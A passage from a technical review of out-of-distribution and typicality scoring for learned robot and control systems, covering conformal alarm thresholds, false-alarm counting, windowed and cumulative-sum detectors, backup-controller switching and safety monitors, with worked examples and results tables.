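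The benefit of adapting the number of prototypes is also uncertain. PID missed 25% of far OOD images when it split prototypes at 2.0 times the average variance, but 37% at 1.9 times and 39% at 2.1 times. Because such small changes made the result so much worse, the 25% may be partly luck. When the researchers randomly reassigned the prototype counts in APEX's basic version to the wrong classes, the share of missed images rose only from 30.1% to 30.8%, which is less than the reported variation of 1.3 percentage points.

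Both methods use prototypes to shape the representation during training, but their final score is a Mahalanobis distance rather than the distance to the nearest prototype. APEX divides this distance by a larger number for classes with better prototypes, which has the same effect as giving those classes a larger η. On 100 classes of ImageNet, APEX had an AUROC of 0.943 for far OOD images, compared with 0.927 for nearest-neighbour distance with contrastive training.

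### Comparing the nearest cluster with the others

Another kind of relative score asks how clearly an input belongs to one cluster. Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025), in *SHRUG-FM*, use one to judge when a model of satellite images is likely to fail. They group the model's training representations into 64 clusters with k-means, which needs no labels. For each new image, they divide the distance to every centre by the average distance within that cluster. The relative score is

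S = Σ (dⱼ − d_c)

where d_c is the scaled distance to the nearest centre and the sum covers the other clusters j. A high score means that one cluster is much closer than the rest.

On its own, this score has the same weakness as fuzzy memberships. Suppose two clusters on a line have centres at 0 and 10, each with an average distance of 1. An input at 0 scores 10 − 0 = 10. An input at −100 scores 110 − 100 = 10, so it looks just as familiar. An input at 5 is much closer to the data than the one at −100 but scores 0.

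Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues also use the scaled distance to the nearest centre, which is 100 for the remote input. This score ranks inputs exactly as maximum typicality does if each cluster's η is the square of its average distance. They add two other signals, physical facts about the location (such as elevation and land cover) and the disagreement among several models. A small decision tree, fitted to known successes and failures, combines the signals. On maps of burn scars, floods and landslides, the predictions the tree accepted failed less often than the full set.

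### Applying these results to controllers

Some of these remedies need no class labels. Rescaling feature vectors, fitting a single Gaussian and finding prototypes with k-means need only recorded representations. Van Amersfoort and colleagues' distance constraint also works when a network predicts continuous numbers, as many controllers do, although they tested this by predicting treatment effects, not on a control task.

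Supervised contrastive training is harder to adapt. Discrete actions could serve as labels, as they did for the clusters in Zhang and colleagues' work on Atari agents. But a lander may fire its main engine both high above the ground and just before touchdown. Training with action labels would pull the representations of these states together, removing a difference that a monitor might need. Several prototypes per action would suit such data better than one.

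Self-supervised training has a different problem, because it pushes apart all images except altered copies of the same one. Consecutive camera frames are almost identical, so a training batch should not treat them as unrelated. If the alterations include random changes of colour or brightness, the network learns to ignore such changes, and a camera fault that changes the colours may then go unnoticed.

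Correlation in time also affects APEX's method for choosing the number of prototypes. It minimises

N ln n − 2 ln L

where N is the number of values to estimate, n is the number of training points and L is the likelihood of the data. If every one of 1,000 frames appeared 50 times, the log-likelihood would become 50 times larger. The penalty per estimated value would rise only from ln 1,000 = 6.9 to ln 50,000 = 10.8. The criterion would therefore favour far too many prototypes, unless someone first thinned out the recording.

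No choice of prototypes can restore what the controller's network has discarded, so a monitor may need a second source of information. It could compute one typicality score from the controller's representation and another from an unchanged general-purpose encoder. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the two scores detect different kinds of unfamiliar input. Simple measurements of the raw input, such as average brightness or colour, could cover some of the remaining faults with little computation. For the steering network, checking whether the average road colour is outside the training range would detect the snow, but it would also flag the red paint.

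## How is a score turned into an alarm, and does the alarm make a controller safer?

Before a monitor can use a typicality score to warn a person or hand over to a backup controller, someone has to choose the score at which it raises an alarm. Nobody can record every possible fault in advance, so this threshold usually comes from healthy runs alone.

### Percentiles and maximum scores

The simplest rule sets the alarm threshold at a high percentile of the anomaly scores from healthy runs. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) used the 99th percentile of scores from separate healthy runs, so about 1% of healthy time steps raise an alarm. For typicality, the equivalent is the 1st percentile, because low values are suspicious.

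A more cautious rule sets the threshold at the largest healthy score, as Mittag and colleagues did for their dynamics model. If n healthy scores are independent, a new one exceeds the largest of them with probability 1/(n + 1), so false alarms become rarer as the recordings get longer. But the threshold can only rise as data are added, and a single glitch in the recordings can raise it above the scores of most faults.

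### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration chooses the percentile so that a stated false-alarm rate holds even with few recordings. It usually works on whole runs:

1. Record n healthy runs that played no part in fitting the clusters.
2. Compute the anomaly score at every step, and keep the highest score from each run.
3. Choose α, the acceptable share of healthy runs with a false alarm.
4. Sort the n maxima from lowest to highest. The threshold is the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

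Suppose nine healthy runs have maximum negative log typicalities of 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6 and 3.4. With α at 20%, 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest value, 2.6, which is a typicality of 0.07. If a tenth run is healthy and comes from the same conditions, its maximum is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. It exceeds 2.6 only if it is one of the two largest, so the probability of a false alarm is 20%.

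*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs and an α of 5%. The threshold's position among the sorted maxima is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 maxima. With 18 runs, the position would be 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19. There would be only 18 maxima, so no finite threshold could give the guarantee.

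The "+ 1" in the formula matters for small samples. With 20 runs, the uncorrected 95th percentile is the 19th-smallest value, which a new healthy run exceeds with probability 2/21, or about 9.5%. This is almost twice the intended 5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits this kind of correction and treats its error rate as approximate.

A constant threshold is a poor fit for a lander, whose healthy scores change during the flight. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on detecting failures in robot manipulation, uses a threshold that varies with the time step t:

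δₜ = μₜ + qσₜ

Here μₜ is the average healthy score at that step, and σₜ measures how much healthy runs vary around it. For each calibration run, the method finds the largest value of (score − μₜ)/σₜ, and q is a high percentile of these values. Because the calibration runs are used to compute both μₜ and q, they fit the averages slightly better than a new run would. An exact guarantee would need separate runs for computing μₜ and q.

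Römer and colleagues also tried taking a separate percentile of the healthy scores at each time step. Their guarantee does not cover this simpler version, because every step of a run adds another chance of a false alarm.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A conformal guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't limit missed faults. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* explains that nobody can guarantee detection without examples of failure or assumptions about what unfamiliar inputs look like. For example, a threshold that flags 1% of healthy states flags only about 1% of delayed observations. The guarantee also doesn't cover unfamiliar runs that would have succeeded, so alarms on those can be frequent.

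Prashant and colleagues nevertheless claim to guarantee a detection rate using only normal data. Taken literally, their rule for a 95% guarantee sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of normal errors, so a single network would flag 95% of normal transitions. They raise an alarm only if the errors of all five networks exceed the threshold, but this would still flag 77% of normal transitions if the errors were independent. They concede that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate. Even with that many false alarms, the guarantee does not follow, because a fault might leave the errors unchanged.

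The stated false-alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. If the threshold is the highest score in 19 calibration runs, the true rate averages 5%, but it exceeds 10% for about 14% of calibration sets. The stated rate also applies only while conditions stay the same. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware and drifting sensors invalidate the guarantee, and recommends recalibrating robots in long-term use.

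### Counting false alarms

Even a low false-positive rate can produce too many false alarms when a monitor runs at the speed of a controller. At 20 decisions per second, a monitor makes 1,200 decisions per minute, so a false-positive rate of 1% gives an average of 12 false alarms per minute. Averaging one per hour would require a rate of 1 in 72,000, or about 0.0014%. Estimating a percentile that extreme takes many hours of healthy recordings.

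The average of 12 flagged frames holds whether or not the frames are independent, but independence affects when they occur. Because consecutive frames are similar, all 12 may come in one 0.6-second burst, followed by a minute with none. An operator would probably count that burst as one alarm.

A guarantee on the false alarm rate for whole runs is more practical. If a robot repeats a task every two minutes and 5% of healthy runs cause a false alarm, the robot stops needlessly about three times every two hours. Real faults may be much rarer. If one occurs every 100 hours, more than 99% of alarms would be false even if the monitor caught every fault.

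### Windows and cumulative sums

One remedy is to require several suspicious frames in a row before raising an alarm. If 1% of healthy frames were suspicious and frames were independent, three in a row would have a probability of one in a million, or about once every 14 hours at 20 frames per second. But if each suspicious frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81%, barely below the 1% for single frames. Requiring three frames also delays every alarm by at least two frames.

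Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees*, developed a window rule that allows for dependent frames. It extends their earlier detector, which stores real training samples as memories. The anomaly score is now simply the distance to the nearest memory, so it ranks inputs exactly as maximum typicality with equal scales does. They convert each score into a p-value:

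p = (number of calibration scores at least as high + 1) / (n + 1)

For a healthy frame, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a low value is suspicious. The detector combines the p-values in a window using the harmonic mean, which is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For five values of 0.5 and one of 0.01, the harmonic mean is 6/(10 + 100) = 0.055. With three of each, it is 0.020. The detector raises an alarm when the harmonic mean falls below a critical value that depends on the window length and the permitted false-alarm rate.

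The harmonic mean does not require independent p-values, but the proof still assumes independent calibration data. Yang and colleagues drew their 1,000 calibration frames from about 20 simulated drives, so the frames contain much less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. Still, the average share of false alarms stayed within the chosen rate when they repeated the test with ten random splits of the data.

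Longer windows reduced false alarms but cost time. With a window of six frames, Yang and colleagues detected all 27 snowy drives after an average of 6.0 frames, or 0.3 seconds, while a detector based on an autoencoder needed 1.3 frames. The same trade-off appeared on the small racing car whose LiDAR readings suffer from reflections:

| Window and permitted false-alarm rate | Crashes predicted | Predictions that were false | Average warning |
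|---|---|---|---|
| 10 scans, 0.1% | 91% | 41% | 24.5 steps |
| 20 scans, 0.05% | 75% | 18% | 13.7 steps |

Smoothing the score also delays the alarm. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* averages each score over 50 samples, with the most weight on the latest. If the weights decline linearly, the average takes 15 samples to reflect half of a sudden jump, compared with 25 if all weights are equal.

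A cumulative sum has no fixed window. It adds up how far each score e exceeds its healthy average ν, minus an allowance k, and never falls below zero:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

Suppose healthy scores average 1, the allowance is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 5. In healthy operation, the sum loses 0.5 per step on average and stays near zero. A fault that raises the score to 2 adds 0.5 to the sum per step and reaches the threshold after ten steps, while one that raises it to 6 reaches it after two. A fault that raises the score to 1.4 may never cause an alarm.

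The cumulative sum was not the best detector of gradual change in Mittag and colleagues' benchmark, although it should suit slow drift. One likely reason is that scores can also rise during a healthy flight, and the sum accumulates that rise as if it were a fault.

### Good ranking, late warning

A score with a good AUROC can still cross the alarm threshold too late. In the same lander benchmark, the dynamics model had the best average AUROC but took 271.9 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm (5.4 seconds at fifty steps per second). The Mahalanobis distance had a much lower AUROC but took only 108.9 steps (2.2 seconds).

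The gap was even larger for some individual faults:

| Fault | Detector with the best AUROC | Its delay | Fastest detector | Its delay | Its AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime switch | Kernel density | 0 | Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 0.98 |
| Stuck engine command | Kernel density | 45 | Mahalanobis distance | 32 | 0.89 |
| Every change in state enlarged | Dynamics model | 297 | Time-series features | 27 | 0.90 |
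| Changes enlarged gradually | Dynamics model | 326 | Time-series features | 81 | 0.80 |
| Delayed observations | Dynamics model | 323 | Time-series features | 73 | 0.53 |
| Changes enlarged only when the main engine fires | Dynamics model | 334 | Cumulative sum | 146 | 0.47 |

The dynamics model was slow to raise alarms mainly because its threshold was the largest healthy score, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile. In Mittag and colleagues' later study, where the thresholds were more comparable, the dynamics model raised alarms sooner than the Mahalanobis distance did.

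A short delay also doesn't prove that a detector is good. In the last two rows, the fastest detectors had AUROCs close to chance, so many of their alarms would probably have come even without a fault. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can get a low detection time by raising an alarm immediately on every run. The paper therefore also reports a time-weighted accuracy, which equals ordinary accuracy only if every detected failure triggers an alarm at the first step.

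### Switching to a backup controller

An alarm makes a controller safer only if it triggers a useful response. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) proposes switching controllers in a simulated particle accelerator. The learned controller sets the strengths of 22 magnets that focus the beam. It works quickly under familiar conditions, but bad settings can steer the beam into the wall of its pipe.

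The backup is extremum seeking, a method that gradually adjusts the magnets to improve a measured result and needs no model of the accelerator. It can handle changed conditions, but with 22 magnets it can be slow or settle on mediocre settings. It therefore starts from the settings that the learned controller recommends, which is risky if the conditions are already unfamiliar to that controller.

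An autoencoder compresses each beam profile from 16,000 numbers to three. The system uses the learned controller while the squared Mahalanobis distance of these three numbers is below a threshold, and extremum seeking otherwise. A threshold on typicality with one cluster would give the same decision.

Saxena and Scheinker tested the score by moving one magnet by up to a metre. Distances were roughly 2 to 4 for normal profiles and 5 to 6 when the magnet had moved farthest. Under the standard Gaussian they assume, only about a quarter of normal profiles would lie beyond 2, so the threshold should come from recorded distances rather than theory.

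They showed that the distances separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but left testing the complete system to future work. It is therefore unknown whether the system would switch to the backup in time, or whether the backup would save the beam. The system could also switch back and forth if the distance hovers around the threshold.

### Do the alarms come in time to prevent accidents?

Haider and colleagues tested this more directly on a simulated robot arm that moves a box to a target. The controller succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary runs. They then changed the task in five ways and recorded 100 runs with each change. They counted a run as an accident if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

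For each accident, they replayed the run and froze the arm at earlier and earlier steps until the accident no longer happened. The last moment when stopping the arm would have prevented the accident was, on average, 10 to 20 steps before it. An alarm counted as timely only if it came before that moment.

Two of their detectors were the dynamics model and nearest-neighbour distance, which is equivalent to a form of typicality if it uses one neighbour. The counts of timely alarms below follow from their published rates:

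| Change | Accidents | Preventable by freezing | Timely alarms, nearest-neighbour | Timely alarms, dynamics model | Accident-free runs with an alarm, nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 52 | 51 | 43 | 51 | 100% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 3 | 13 | 40% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 21 | 29 | 97% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 86% |
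| Box already moving | 68 | 27 | 12 | 20 | 100% |
| Total | 198 | 151 | 90 | 122 | |

Both detectors had an average AUROC of 0.90, but the dynamics model gave 122 timely alarms and nearest-neighbour distance gave 90. The relative difference was largest for the heavy box. Its position and speed look ordinary until the arm tries to lift it, so there is little for a score based on single states to detect. Nearest-neighbour distance did better for the box near the table's edge, which is an unusual state from the start.

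For the moving box, even a perfect detector could have prevented only 27 of 68 accidents by freezing the arm, because a box that slides toward the edge falls whether or not the arm moves. A backup that caught the box might have prevented more.

Most alarms in accident-free runs occurred when the task had changed, so they were false only as warnings of danger. Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is sensitive but not specific, and that it cannot determine whether an unfamiliar situation is a threat.

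### Predicting violations directly

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* for monitoring safety instead of familiarity. They trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the pole stayed safely upright even though the likelihood of the motion under a kernel density estimate dropped sharply. A typicality threshold would have raised unnecessary alarms in many of these runs.

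Their monitor uses a car's last five states to predict the next five. It computes the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle, subtracts the required minimum, and raises an alarm if the result is below a safety margin C. The margin adapts to recent errors through a target rate δₜ:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the true result was worse than predicted by more than C, and 0 otherwise. C is the 1 − δₜ quantile of past errors. When eₜ is 1, δₜ falls, which raises C and widens the margin. The monitor also saves badly predicted trajectories, groups them with k-means, and trains a new predictor for each group. It then uses the predictor whose group best matches the car's recent motion.

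These are the results for a simulated racing car with five of its 21 LiDAR rays missing:

| Monitor | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct | Average warning, out of 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| With adaptive margin | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| With adaptive margin and new predictors | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the new predictors, which had learned from runs with the same fault. The first car to meet a new fault would not have such predictors. Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor knows the exact positions of the car and every obstacle. A camera-based robot has to estimate these positions, and an unfamiliar image could make the estimates wrong. A typicality score could help by checking the monitor's inputs.

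The adaptive margin's guarantee holds even when conditions change, but only on average over a long time. With δ at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, as in these tests, the formula guarantees that at least 79.5% of predictions stay within the margin over 200 steps, but gives no guarantee over 20 steps. Errors can also cluster where they matter most. Lin and colleagues saw performance drop suddenly where driving was difficult, such as at sharp corners.

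### Stopping too often or acting blindly

Whether to stop at an alarm depends on how much worse an accident is than a needless stop. In Haider and colleagues' test with the box near the table's edge, stopping at every nearest-neighbour alarm could have prevented 11 accidents. It would also have stopped 76 accident-free runs, at least 65 of which would have completed the task. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if an accident is at least six times as bad as an unfinished task.

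With the oversized box, the same policy could have prevented 43 accidents in 100 runs. It would have interrupted few successful runs, because the controller completed only 14. Stopping would be worthwhile even if an accident were only a third as bad as an unfinished task. But the operator cannot tell from the score which of the two situations the robot is in.

A monitor can reduce this problem by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. Crossing a low threshold can trigger a mild response, such as slowing down or asking a person to look, and crossing a higher one can stop the robot. Haider and colleagues make a similar point about autonomous vehicles, which may slow down in an unknown situation but must never crash. A lander in mid-air cannot stop and wait for help, so it needs a backup controller that can land it despite the fault.
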